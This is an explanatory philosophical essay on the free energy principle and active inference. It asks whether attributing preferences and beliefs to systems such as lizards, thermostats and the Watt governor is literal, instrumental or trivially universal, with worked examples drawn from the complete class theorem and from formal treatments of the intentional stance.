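# Are free-energy attributions of preference literal, instrumental or trivially universal?

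## What does it mean to attribute a preference in free-energy terms?

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of what systems do if they persist and stay distinct from their surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it as a unified theory of brain function, and its proponents, as Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff recount, have since extended it to how all organisms resist disorder. Its central claim is that one can describe any system that persists in this way as if it were minimizing a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Under that description, the system has a model of its world, has beliefs about what is happening in it, and prefers some states to others.

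Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what things must do given that they exist, whereas many theories in biology are about what things must do in order to exist. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which is not enough on its own to work out how to throw a ball. A modeller gets falsifiable predictions only by committing to a specific model of a specific system. Active inference is the family of models built for this purpose, and it treats perception, action and planning as inference. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats the principle as following from assumptions about living systems, and any account of how a brain carries it out as a hypothesis.

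The preferences in these models are probabilities, and it takes a little arithmetic to see how.

### Surprisal and free energy

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. Suppose a lizard can feel whether its skin is warm but cannot tell directly whether the sun is out. Its model assigns equal probability to sun and cloud, and warm skin has a probability of 0.8 under sun and 0.2 under cloud, so the overall probability of warm skin is 0.5. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. Warm skin therefore has a surprisal of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

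By Bayes' rule, a lizard that feels warm should now put 0.8 on sun. In a realistic model that exact answer is out of reach, because the overall probability of an observation is a sum over every combination of hidden causes. Statisticians therefore start from an approximate distribution Q and improve it, and variational free energy is the score they improve it by. With s for the observation and x for the hidden causes:

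F = KL[Q(x) || P(x|s)] − ln P(s)

The last term is the surprisal. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln Q(x) − ln P(x|s), which measures how far the approximate beliefs lie from the exact ones. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This is Gibbs' inequality, which *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) uses at this step. So F can never be less than the surprisal. If the lizard's Q stays at even odds after its skin has warmed, the divergence is 0.223 nats and F is 0.916. Once Q moves to 0.8, the divergence is zero and F equals the surprisal, 0.693.

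F is also easier to compute because it equals the average under Q of ln Q(x) − ln P(x,s), and a generative model supplies the joint probability P(x,s).

A system can reduce F either by changing Q to fit the observation, which is perception in this framework, or by acting to get an observation that is more probable under its model. The framework also uses psychological words in technical senses. Da Costa and colleagues note that by "beliefs" they mean probability distributions, not the beliefs of everyday psychology, and that high surprisal does not mean that anyone consciously feels surprised. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) traces the usage to neuroscientists' choice to read probabilities as degrees of belief, after which "belief" and "probability distribution" became interchangeable.

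### How a probability becomes a preference

A creature that cared only for predictability could shut itself in a dark room and stay there. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, recall this old objection and the usual reply that an agent's model can predict rewarding states. A cold, empty room would surprise a lizard whose model predicts warmth and food.

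Suppose the model gives warm a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. The surprisal of warm is then 0.105 nats and that of cold is 2.303. The strength of the lizard's preference for warmth is the difference, ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. With a prior of 0.99 to 0.01 it would be 4.6 nats, and with even odds it would be zero. A probability distribution read this way is called a prior preference.

Any list of costs can also be converted into probabilities by giving each outcome a probability proportional to e raised to minus its cost, so that outcomes with higher costs are less probable. Friston, Adams and Montague replace cost functions with priors in a similar way, so that costly states are surprising and action avoids them. They complain that conventional theories of reward are circular, because they define optimal behaviour as whatever maximizes value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes.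 Priors are supposed to avoid this circularity because one can ask where a prior came from. Critics of the free energy principle have since made much the same complaint about priors.

The 0.9 is an odd belief because, as a forecast, it would be wrong on most cold mornings, and a lizard that learned from experience would soon give it up. Da Costa and colleagues describe an optimism bias in the agent's model. They suggest, for example, that people are born with a prior for body temperature around 37 °C, so rigid that no experience can revise it. A belief that evidence cannot change, and that the body works to make true, plays the role philosophers normally give to a desire. Yet the equations contain no separate term for desire, and Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, respond to the worry that this omission makes the framework conflict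 with ordinary explanations of action. *Active Inference* (2026) goes further and treats the log-prior as an explicit encoding of what the agent "wants".

### Choosing between plans

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations already in hand. A plan needs a score for observations that have not happened yet, and this is the expected free energy, which makes a plan more likely to win the better its predicted outcomes match the prior preference and the more it will teach the agent. With P* for the prior preference, Da Costa and colleagues' version for preferences over observations comes to

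G(plan) = KL[Q(s|plan) || P*(s)] + expected ambiguity

where ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observations even if the hidden causes were known. Switching on a light lowers it.

Suppose ambiguity is zero and the lizard has the 0.9 to 0.1 preference for warmth. Staying in the burrow offers an even chance of warmth and scores 0.51 nats. Moving to a rock that is warm nine times in ten scores zero, the best possible. A plan that guaranteed warmth would score 0.105, slightly worse than the rock, because the divergence measures any mismatch with the target distribution, including too much warmth. A prior preference in this formula is therefore not quite a utility to maximize.

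In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) found a related effect in simulation. Their agents sometimes rated untried plans above plans that worked, because a vague prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong place is. For the lizard, a plan with unknown results (0.51 nats) scores better than one that leads to cold nine times in ten (1.76 nats).

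Precision is inverse variance, or more loosely the weight that a signal, a belief or a choice rule carries. In a choice, it determines how reliably the agent picks the better-scoring plan. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) describe an agent with high precision as almost always choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy, and one with very low precision as choosing more or less at random. At a precision of 1, the lizard goes to the rock rather than the burrow with probability 0.63. This probability rises to 0.99 at a precision of 10 and falls to 0.5 at zero. The same behaviour can therefore reflect a strong preference or a high precision, which matters when inferring preferences from behaviour.

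### One word for two distributions

So far the prior preference has been something a modeller writes down. Torresan and colleagues say that somebody has to specify this distribution in advance, because active inference agents cannot in general learn what they should do. In their experiment, simulated agents had to cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the other. The researchers varied whether the preference was concentrated on one tile or spread over several, and whether it supplied intermediate goals. Agents with concentrated preferences and intermediate goals all succeeded from the eighth episode onwards, while agents without intermediate goals learned more slowly and kept making mistakes. All the agents minimized free energy, and the difference in what they pursued came from the researchers. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing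 a reward function. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) distinguishes the two on the ground that rewards attach to outcomes and preferences to an agent's beliefs, but the modeller still has to specify the preferences.

The literature also uses "preference" for a system's steady-state density, which nobody writes down. This is the probability distribution over the system's states that no longer changes with time. Da Costa and colleagues describe it as the distribution to which a system returns after a disturbance, and in brackets call it "the agent's preferences". Suppose a heated room's temperature follows a bell curve around 20 °C with a standard deviation of one degree. A reading of 22 °C then has 2 nats more surprisal than a reading of 20 °C, and the room tends to drift back. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) splits a system's motion in general into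 a component that drives it toward more probable states and one that circulates among states without altering the density. This account is ordinary physics until a further interpretation adds beliefs.

That interpretation relies on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside it. In a single cell, the blanket might be the membrane and the filaments just beneath it, if the interior and the surroundings affect each other only through them. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues argue that if a system has a blanket and a steady state, its internal states move as if they were updating beliefs about the outside. Both the derivation and the reality of the blankets are disputed.

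The two meanings can give different answers for the same system. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room with a broken window, and the heater runs all night but the room stays around 14 °C. If the preference is the target that a modeller would write into a planning model, it is 20 °C and the system is failing to satisfy it. If the preference is the steady-state density, the room prefers 14 °C and its preference is satisfied. The grid world has the same gap. The goal is four moves away and an episode has five steps, so even a perfect agent spends at most a fifth of its time on the tile where its written preference puts most of the probability. Showing that a system has a steady-state density does not by itself show that it has a target.

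### Three readings

On the literal reading, free-energy models describe what a system really believes and prefers. The thermostat would then really want the room at 20 °C, and an animal's hunger would consist, at least in part, in a distribution over bodily states that its nervous system encodes and acts on. A literalist could accept the animal's preference but reject the thermostat's, using the distinction that *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) draws between being a model and having one. A Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, is a model of its environment from an outside observer's standpoint, while a brain may have a model that it uses to make inferences.

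On the instrumental reading, the models are tools. Saying that a thermostat "prefers 20 °C" helps us work out when the heater will come on, and saying that an animal prefers food helps us organize observations of its foraging, whether or not anything in its brain corresponds to the distribution. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) is close to this position when it calls the principle a "descriptive equivalence" that recasts physical dynamics in inferential terms. The tool may not always be a good one. Steven Byrnes, in the essay *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, holds that a thermostat is easier to understand as a plain feedback controller. Even so, *Predictive Coding* (2021) reports that PID control, a standard feedback method for holding a motor or heater at a set-point, is a special case of predictive coding, and suggests that knowing this could help engineers extend PID control.

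To say that a system behaves "as if" it had certain preferences is to claim that it behaves as something with those preferences would, while leaving open whether it has them. The phrase is used throughout this literature, and it does not by itself imply instrumentalism. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston says that it stands for a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. He points out that the moon moves as if it were a spherical body, and that for an astronomer this involves no approximation.

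The attributions may instead be trivially universal. The thermostat would then have a preference only in the sense that anything that does anything has one. Saying that the hungry animal prefers food would add nothing to a record of what it ate, because if it had starved beside a full bowl, the modeller would have credited it with a preference for starving. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) identifies generality as the core criticism of the free energy principle, and trivial universality is the form of that criticism that applies to preferences.

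An attribution can be trivial and still be true. Every solid object has a centre of mass, so saying that a particular chair has one is uninformative, but knowing where it is lets us predict whether the chair will tip over. It could likewise be true that lizards, thermostats and stones all have some prior preference. A literalist could accept this for all of them, even though saying only that one of them has a preference would be uninformative. To show that the attribution is false of the thermostat, a critic has to name a condition for preferring that the thermostat fails to meet. A critic who calls the attribution trivial doesn't need such a condition, but does have to argue that detailed attributions are just as uninformative, so that "warm over cold by 2.2 nats" would be compatible with anything the lizard did.

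## What does the complete class theorem prove about behaviour and priors?

The complete class theorem, a statistical result that goes back to Abraham Wald in 1947, covers only some behaviours, although people who hold that any behaviour would look optimal under some prior usually cite it.

Wald studied how to act on uncertain data. In his framework, a decision rule assigns an action to each possible observation. The rule's risk in a given state of the world is its average loss over the observations that state might produce. One rule dominates another if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule for a given prior has the lowest possible average risk across states, weighted by that prior.

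Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves a version of the theorem for a finite number of states. The theorem takes as fixed the probability of each observation in each state, the available actions, and the loss function. If the observations and actions are also finite in number, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The theorem gets its name because the Bayes rules form a complete class, meaning that every rule outside the class has a better one inside it.

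### A lizard with an unreliable signal

The lizard from the last section faces a problem of this kind. Its skin is warm with probability 0.8 under sun and 0.2 under cloud, so its skin temperature matches the weather 80% of the time. Suppose the lizard has to bask or hide, and loses 1 if it basks under cloud or hides under sun. Leaving aside random choices, it has four possible rules.

| Rule | Risk under sun | Risk under cloud | Prior probabilities of sun for which the rule is optimal |
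|---|---|---|---|
| Always bask | 0 | 1 | 0.8 and above |
| Always hide | 1 | 0 | 0.2 and below |
| Follow the signal (bask when warm) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Invert the signal (bask when cool) | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |

Rougier proves the two-state case with a picture. Each rule is a point, with its risk under sun on the horizontal axis and its risk under cloud on the vertical axis. The lizard can also choose between rules at random, which gives it the average of their risks, weighted by the probability of choosing each rule. The attainable points therefore fill a four-sided figure whose corners are unmixed rules. This figure is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A point is admissible if no other attainable point lies directly below it, directly to its left, or both below and to the left. The admissible points are therefore those on the lower-left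 edge, which runs from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) and then to (1, 0).

Suppose a prior gives sun the probability p. The average risk of a rule is then p times its risk under sun plus (1 − p) times its risk under cloud, and points with equal averages lie on a straight line of slope −p/(1 − p). As this line moves up from the origin, the first point of the figure it touches is the Bayes rule. With p at 0.5 the slope is −1 and the line touches at (0.2, 0.2), so the lizard should follow the signal. With p at 0.8 the slope is −4 and the line touches the whole edge from (0.2, 0.2) to (0, 1), so following the signal and always basking are equally good.

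We can work back from any admissible rule to a prior. The region below and to the left of the rule's point contains no attainable points, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. So some line passes through the point with the figure on one side and the empty region on the other. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the empty region. Its two coefficients are therefore both zero or positive, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a prior.

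If the lizard inverts the signal, hiding whenever it feels warm and basking whenever it feels cool, its risks are at the far corner of the figure, (0.8, 0.8). Its average risk is then 0.8 whatever the prior, while following the signal always averages 0.2. An observer who saw the lizard invert the signal, and who knew the losses and the reliability of its skin, could therefore rule out every prior.

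The observer could still count the lizard as rational by changing something that the theorem holds fixed. If the losses are reversed, so that the lizard does better by basking under cloud, inverting has a risk of 0.2 in both states and is optimal for priors between 0.2 and 0.8. The same happens if the losses stay as they were but the lizard wrongly believes that warm skin is a sign of cloud. If the lizard could also run in circles, at a loss of 2 in any weather, no belief about the weather or its skin would make that optimal, and only a different loss function could. The claim that any behaviour is optimal therefore follows only when the modeller may choose the loss as well as the prior.

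Even a free choice of loss is not always enough. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, has an example with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. A player sees one ball and must name the urn it came from, losing 10 for wrongly naming urn 2 and 6 for wrongly naming urn 1. Four of the eight possible rules are inadmissible, including the rule that names urn 1 on red or green and urn 2 on blue.

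Now suppose the losses can vary. Red is the strongest evidence for urn 2, green is the strongest evidence for urn 1, and blue is in between. The difference in expected loss between the two guesses is linear in the probability of urn 1, so if urn 1 is the better guess after both red and green, it must also be better after blue. No loss that depends only on the guess and the urn can therefore favour this player's rule, unless it leaves the player indifferent between the guesses whatever the colour. To make sense of the rule, we would need a loss that also depends on the colour, such as one that reflects a dislike of saying "urn 1" while holding a blue ball.

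### Larger problems

Most problems that organisms face have more than a handful of states, and the theorem then needs further conditions. As *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts, Wald worked with compact spaces of states (roughly, bounded ones that include their own edges) and showed that the Bayes rules are essentially complete, meaning that for any rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) uses the geometry of the lizard's case to prove a theorem of this type, adding the conditions that risks vary continuously with the state and that the set of attainable risks includes its lower boundary.

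If the original rule is admissible, the Bayes rule can only match it, so the original must also be a Bayes rule. If it is inadmissible, we learn only that some Bayes rule is at least as good, which does not justify what the system actually does.

Under weaker conditions, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule for any single prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the general result that an admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. Suppose a creature estimates the temperature outside by taking the reading of a noisy internal thermometer at face value. If its prior were a bell curve, its best estimate would lie between the reading and the centre of the curve. Widening the curve brings the estimate closer to the reading, but the two coincide only in the limit of an infinitely wide curve, which is not a probability distribution.

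Active-inference papers often cite a later theorem by the statistician Lawrence Brown, from *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* (1981). Brown assumes a finite number of possible observations and builds the complete class in steps, solving a modified version of the problem at each one. A single step may not be enough. For example, if someone tosses a coin twice and estimates its chance of heads by the share of heads, the estimate is 0, ½ or 1. If the loss is the squared error, 0 is the best estimate after two tails only if the prior excludes every coin that sometimes lands heads and sometimes tails. But such a prior gives one head and one tail no chance of happening, so after that result an estimate of 0.9 is as optimal under the prior as ½.

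The remedy is to add another prior for the results that the original one ruled out. Hsuan (1979), in *A Stepwise Bayesian Procedure*, observes that many appealing and admissible estimates cannot be derived from a single prior in the ordinary way, and shows that a stepwise method recovers all of them when there are finitely many states and the loss is strictly convex. For coins in general, Skibinsky and Rukhin, in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, start from a similar result, in which an admissible estimate can be 0 up to some number of heads and depends on a prior only above that number. If an animal behaved like the coin-tosser, a literalist would have the awkward task of attributing to it one set of beliefs for most occasions and another for occasions it had been certain would never come.

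Some rules that statisticians use are inadmissible, as is the inverting lizard's perverse rule. Rougier gives the example of Stein's paradox. If someone estimates three or more unrelated quantities by taking one noisy reading of each at face value, another rule has a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. Statisticians still use the face-value method. Rougier also points out that comparing rules by risk alone assumes that they take about the same resources to compute. A dominated rule may need less computation, and a modeller who wanted to count that in its favour would have to include computation in the loss.

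### From "admissible" to "any behaviour"

In their 2012 paper on value, Friston and colleagues keep the word "admissible" when they state the theorem. They say that any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function, and that the pair need not be unique. This is already looser than Wald's version, where the loss is fixed first and the theorem supplies only the prior. A rule is admissible relative to a loss, so if the loss may vary along with the prior, requiring admissibility excludes very little. For example, the inverting lizard's rule is optimal given even odds on sun and the reversed losses.

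Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, also keep the qualifier "admissible" and take the cost function as given. They say that "some generative model with prior beliefs" must exist, which leaves both the prior and the believed reliability of the signal free to vary. They acknowledge that the theorem does not specify the form of that model, and they spend most of the paper working out one form for one class of neural networks.

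Other papers drop the condition. Chamberlin (2023), in *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, writes that for any behaviour there is a prior belief that makes it optimal, and applies this to patients' symptoms. Asking what someone would have to believe for a symptom to make sense may well be good therapeutic practice, but the theorem does not guarantee an answer, because a patient's behaviour may be worse by their own standards than some alternative, whatever the world is like.

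*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a paper on the physics behind the free energy principle, says the theorem holds "for any pair of behaviours and preferences". That fixes the preferences, so the inverting lizard is a counterexample. If we read "priors" generously, to include everything the lizard believes about its skin, then the lizard that runs in circles is a counterexample instead.

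The same paper takes the theorem to mean that some internal dynamics exist that encode prior beliefs under which a system's behaviour is optimal. It then concedes that one cannot tell from outside whether the system's actual internal dynamics fit this description. This matters for the literal reading because, even for an admissible lizard, the theorem proves only that a suitable prior exists mathematically, as a solution to an equation does. It does not show whether anything in the lizard corresponds to that prior.

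### Turning losses into priors

In much of active inference there is no separate loss function to hold fixed, because the modeller has already written the losses as probabilities. Friston and colleagues show how to do this for a standard planning problem, defined by a set of states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They take the policy that yields the most reward and calculate how likely each state is to follow each other state under it. They give the agent these probabilities as its prior belief about how its states will unfold. The agent then chooses the action that makes its next observation most probable under that belief, which is the action the policy prescribes.

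In another version, the prior is about the final state. The example is an underpowered car that has to park partway up a hill and can get there only by first climbing the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent starts out believing it will end up at the parking place with zero speed, and infers the control actions that would have brought it there.

Friston and colleagues suggest that replacing costs with priors resolves "in one sense" the problem that different pairs of prior and cost can produce the same decisions. The sense is that a single distribution replaces the pair, but it is less clear whether the problem has gone away.

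Suppose two lizards, Anna and Bela, bask whether their skin is warm or cool. Anna is 90% sure of sun and minds both kinds of mistake equally. Bela thinks sun and cloud equally likely but minds missing the sun nine times as much as basking under cloud. For both of them, the case for basking starts out nine times as strong as the case for hiding. Cool skin divides that ratio by four, to 2.25, so they still bask. Probability and loss affect the choice only through their product.

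A modeller who folds the losses into the prior will give both lizards the same distribution, 0.9 on sun and 0.1 on cloud, with equal losses for the two mistakes. This perfectly predicts what they will do in this situation. But Anna's 0.9 is a forecast, whereas Bela's combines a forecast of 0.5 with a strong dislike of missing the sun. The combined distribution alone doesn't show which lizard it describes. The non-uniqueness therefore remains for anyone who wants to know what a lizard prefers, and the notation makes it harder to see.

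A formula in *Decision, Inference, and Information* has the same structure. It covers a family of methods that includes active inference, and in it the probability of each outcome is proportional to

baseline probability × e^(−γ × loss)

where γ is a weight on the losses, much like the precision of the last section. Suppose the result is the lizard's 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. The baseline might be even, with cold costing ln 9 more than warm (taking γ as 1). It might be three to one in favour of warm, with cold costing ln 3 more. Or it might be nine to one with no difference in cost at all. The paper describes the baseline as encoding "beliefs or preferences", so even the part that is not the loss could be either.

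Many current models don't fully merge beliefs and preferences. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses the exponential formula from the last section to turn rewards into a preference distribution, but keeps it separate from the agent's beliefs about how states change and what observations they produce. This is clearer, and it would let a modeller describe Anna and Bela differently. It also restores the distinction between belief and preference that the 2012 paper had hoped to remove. Both are now probability distributions, but they still have different roles, so a change in one can again be offset by a change in the other.

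The conversion can also lose information about the rewards. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) examines when an agent that minimizes expected free energy will choose the actions that earn the most reward. Its answer uses a preference distribution concentrated entirely on the most rewarding sequences of states. Even then, the standard scheme can guarantee the best action in each state only for planning one step ahead, and longer plans need a more complex recursive method. Such a distribution records which outcomes are best but not how much better they are than the rest, so a lizard that slightly preferred the rock to the burrow would get the same distribution as one that would die in the burrow.

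In their synthesis of active inference, Da Costa and colleagues tie the loss even more closely to the system. They argue that a system that reaches a steady state will appear to behave in a Bayes-optimal way, where the loss is surprisal under the generative model that the system itself entails. The loss therefore comes from the system being assessed, whereas Wald's loss function came from outside the decision rule, and a rule could do badly by it.

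This helps to explain how "admissible" could drop out of the slogan. Friston and colleagues began with the best policy, but their construction doesn't require a good one. If we start from the inverting lizard's policy, the same steps produce a lizard that expects to find itself in the burrow whenever its skin has been warm, and acts to make that come true. We can also construct a matching prior for the player with the blue ball. At least where each action has a predictable result, any behaviour is optimal under some prior of this kind. We don't need Wald's theorem to prove this, because the modeller has copied the behaviour into the prior.

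## Does every system come out with goals and beliefs?

At the end of the last section, a modeller copied a lizard's behaviour into its prior and then found the behaviour optimal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a more general result of this kind for any system that takes in inputs and produces outputs step by step, without relying on the complete class theorem. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. McGregor and colleagues ask which systems a theorist could consistently treat this way, and leave open whether any of them are "true" agents.

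### Any system with inputs and outputs

They represent a system as a transducer. At each step, a transducer produces an output, possibly at random, receives an input, and turns into another transducer that may behave differently. In this sense, a lizard that has just felt warm is a different transducer from one that has just felt cool, because it may do different things next. The description covers only outward behaviour, but it specifies what the lizard would do after every possible series of sensations, which is more than anyone could learn by watching it.

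To attribute goals and beliefs to the lizard, the theorist imagines an environment that responds to the lizard's actions with sensations. At each step the environment may also produce a success signal, which the lizard cannot detect. The lizard's supposed goal is for success to occur at least once. Its supposed beliefs are about how the imagined environment works, which may be nothing like how the real one works. The attribution is permissible if the lizard's behaviour is optimal in the imagined environment, meaning that no other behaviour has a higher probability of ever succeeding.

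Every system has at least one permissible attribution. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper containing the proofs, defines a "doom" environment where success never occurs. All behaviour in doom has the same probability of success, zero, so all of it is optimal.

If we knew only that a lizard believed itself to be in doom, we could not predict anything it did. The two papers therefore also examine when an attribution specifies a system's behaviour, meaning that no other behaviour is optimal in the attributed environment. This is possible for every deterministic system, that is, one that never acts at random, and for no others.

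The proof constructs a suitable environment for each of them. For example, one lizard in the last section inverts its signal, hiding after it feels warm and basking after it feels cool. The environment constructed for it sends warm and cool sensations with equal probability, whatever the lizard does. As long as the lizard has followed its rule so far, each step succeeds with probability ¾. Once the lizard departs from the rule, the environment turns into doom.

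A lizard that follows the rule has a 0.999 probability of succeeding within five steps, and the probability approaches 1 over time. Suppose another lizard breaks the rule only once, by basking on the third step after two warm sensations. Two warm sensations in a row have a probability of ¼, and three steps without success have a probability of 1/64, so this lizard has a 1 in 256 chance of never succeeding. Breaking the rule in any other way also lowers the chance of success, because every series of sensations can occur and no lizard is certain to have succeeded by a given step. Any probability strictly between zero and one would work in place of ¾.

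The inverting lizard "believes" that if it ever does anything other than what it actually does, it will never be able to succeed. We could attribute the same kind of belief to a lizard that runs in circles, or to a clock. Unlike in Wald's framework, nothing is held fixed here, because the theorist chooses the goal and the whole environment together. McGregor and colleagues themselves suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour by such a belief will rarely, if ever, be fruitful.

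Random behaviour, by contrast, is never the only optimal behaviour, because it is a mixture of other behaviours. If a lizard tosses a coin on the first morning to decide whether to bask, its chance of success is the average of the chances of two other lizards, one that basks that morning and one that hides. At least one of those two does at least as well as the coin-tosser.

This changes if the theorist compares the system only with others that have the same limitations. The companion paper adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember passing any. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the chance of leaving at the right one is c(1 − c), which is highest when c is ½. A driver with a memory would continue once and then leave, but among drivers without one, the only optimal driver tosses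 a fair coin at every exit.

Requiring beliefs to change rationally with the evidence doesn't exclude the trivial attributions, because if an attribution is permissible at one step, an updated version of it is permissible at the next. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system also has to assume that it hasn't succeeded yet. McGregor and colleagues give an example where an agent's first move succeeds nine times in ten and takes it to a place where action A would bring another success. Otherwise the move fails and takes the agent to a place where only action B would succeed. If the agent can't tell the places apart, it should choose B, even though A would probably succeed, because its choice matters only if it hasn't already achieved its goal.

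The paper calls its result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some task, then such optimality can't distinguish agents from everything else. Anyone proposing a behavioural test for agency would have to restrict the tasks and justify that restriction separately.

Free-energy models usually attach beliefs to a system's internal states, but this framework ignores those states. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets a stricter standard for machines whose internal states are known. A POMDP is a planning problem in which the planner has only imperfect signs of the true situation. The theorist assigns each machine state a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution must be the one Bayes' rule gives, and the machine's action in each state must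 be optimal given that state's distribution. Even so, McGregor and colleagues report that the conditions for a consistent Bayesian interpretation are fairly weak, and that a machine with one such interpretation has others.

### The steam governor as a perceiver

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, apply active inference to the Watt governor. They chose it because the philosopher Tim van Gelder had made it the standard example of a system that works without representing anything.

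The governor has two balls on hinged arms, which spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again. Let ψ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, and ψ₀ the angle at which the steam exactly balances the engine's load. When the arms are close to ψ₀, the engine's speed obeys

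rate of change of speed = −(k/I) sin(ψ₀) × (ψ − ψ₀)

where I is the flywheel's inertia and k is a constant that relates the position of the arms to the force of the steam. If the arms are too high, the engine slows down, and if they are too low, it speeds up.

Baltieri and colleagues set out to recover this equation from a story about perception and action. They begin with a generative model "from the perspective of a governor":

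ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

In the first line, the arm angle is an observation of a hidden state x, with noise z. In the second, x′ is the rate at which x changes. The hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a speed set by α, apart from further noise w. Both noise terms follow a bell curve, with precisions π₁ for z and π₂ for w.

Let μ be the governor's best estimate of x, and μ′ its estimate of how fast x is changing. The free energy is then approximately

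F = ½[π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π₁π₂)]

The first squared term is the error between the observed and estimated angles. The second is the error between the estimated motion and the motion the model predicts.

The governor reduces F in two ways. With μ′ at zero, as it is near equilibrium, perception changes the estimate at a rate proportional to

π₁(ψ − μ) − π₂α²(μ − ψ₀)

so the observation pulls the estimate towards ψ while the model pulls it towards ψ₀. Action, a, changes the observation itself:

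rate of change of a = −(effect of a on ψ) × π₁(ψ − μ)

Two assumptions turn this into the engineer's equation. The first is that α is very large, which means the model predicts that the arms will return to ψ₀ almost at once. Suppose the precisions are equal and the arms are 10 degrees too high. If α is 10, the estimate μ settles only 0.1 degrees above ψ₀. If α is 0.1, it settles 9.9 degrees above, close to the observed angle. A large α therefore makes the governor a controller, which keeps its estimate near ψ₀ and moves the arms towards it, while a small α makes it a passive perceiver, whose estimate follows the arms. In the limit of large α, μ equals ψ₀, and the action equation depends only on ψ − ψ₀.

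Baltieri and colleagues' other assumption fixes the remaining constants by setting the sensory precision π₁ to k/I and the effect of action on the angle to sin(ψ₀). This makes the action equation identical to the equation for the engine's speed.

These last choices come from the mechanics. For example, doubling the flywheel's inertia halves the precision of the governor's "senses", even though the arms haven't changed. The derivation shows that the engine's motion near equilibrium has the form of prediction-error minimization, and it predicts the same motion as the ordinary equation. It isn't independent evidence that the governor has expectations.

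The derivation doesn't even settle which part of the machine has the goals and beliefs. It recovers the engine's equation, and Baltieri and colleagues say in a footnote that we could equally treat the engine as the agent, acting to control its observations of the governor. They mention that a theory of agency might decide between the two by finding an asymmetry in how they interact, but leave this for later work.

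Baltieri and colleagues also suggest that virtually any system can be described this way. A single example, the governor, can't establish that, but the theorems about transducers provide a firmer basis for a similar claim. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that active inference may have limited power to explain cognition but is useful as a mathematical tool for connecting control theory, cybernetics and neuroscience.

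### Universality as a virtue

Some proponents find active inference appealing largely because of connections like these. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents active inference as a universal language for describing agents. The paper argues that one could rewrite any reinforcement-learning algorithm (a method for training an agent to earn rewards) as an active inference algorithm, if it meets the paper's assumptions. All differences in behaviour would then appear as differences between the agents' models of the world, and researchers could see the assumptions behind each algorithm.

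Their derivation assumes that the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, that the possible histories are countable, and that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the environment determines what the agent senses and does. They interpret the probability of each possible future, given the past, as the agent's preference, and the probability of each future given a particular decision as its prediction. With these definitions, a decision's expected free energy equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent will make it.

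A lizard that basks on 80% of mornings and hides on the rest shows why this works. For a precise agent, each detailed future of the environment is compatible with only one decision. The probability of a future in which the lizard basks is therefore 0.8 times its probability given that the lizard basks. Expected free energy compares these two probabilities, which differ only by the factor of 0.8. Basking therefore scores −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats, and hiding scores −ln 0.2, or 1.609 nats. If the lizard had hidden on 80% of mornings, the scores would be swapped. The more common choice always gets the lower, better score, because the "preference" already includes how often the lizard makes each choice.

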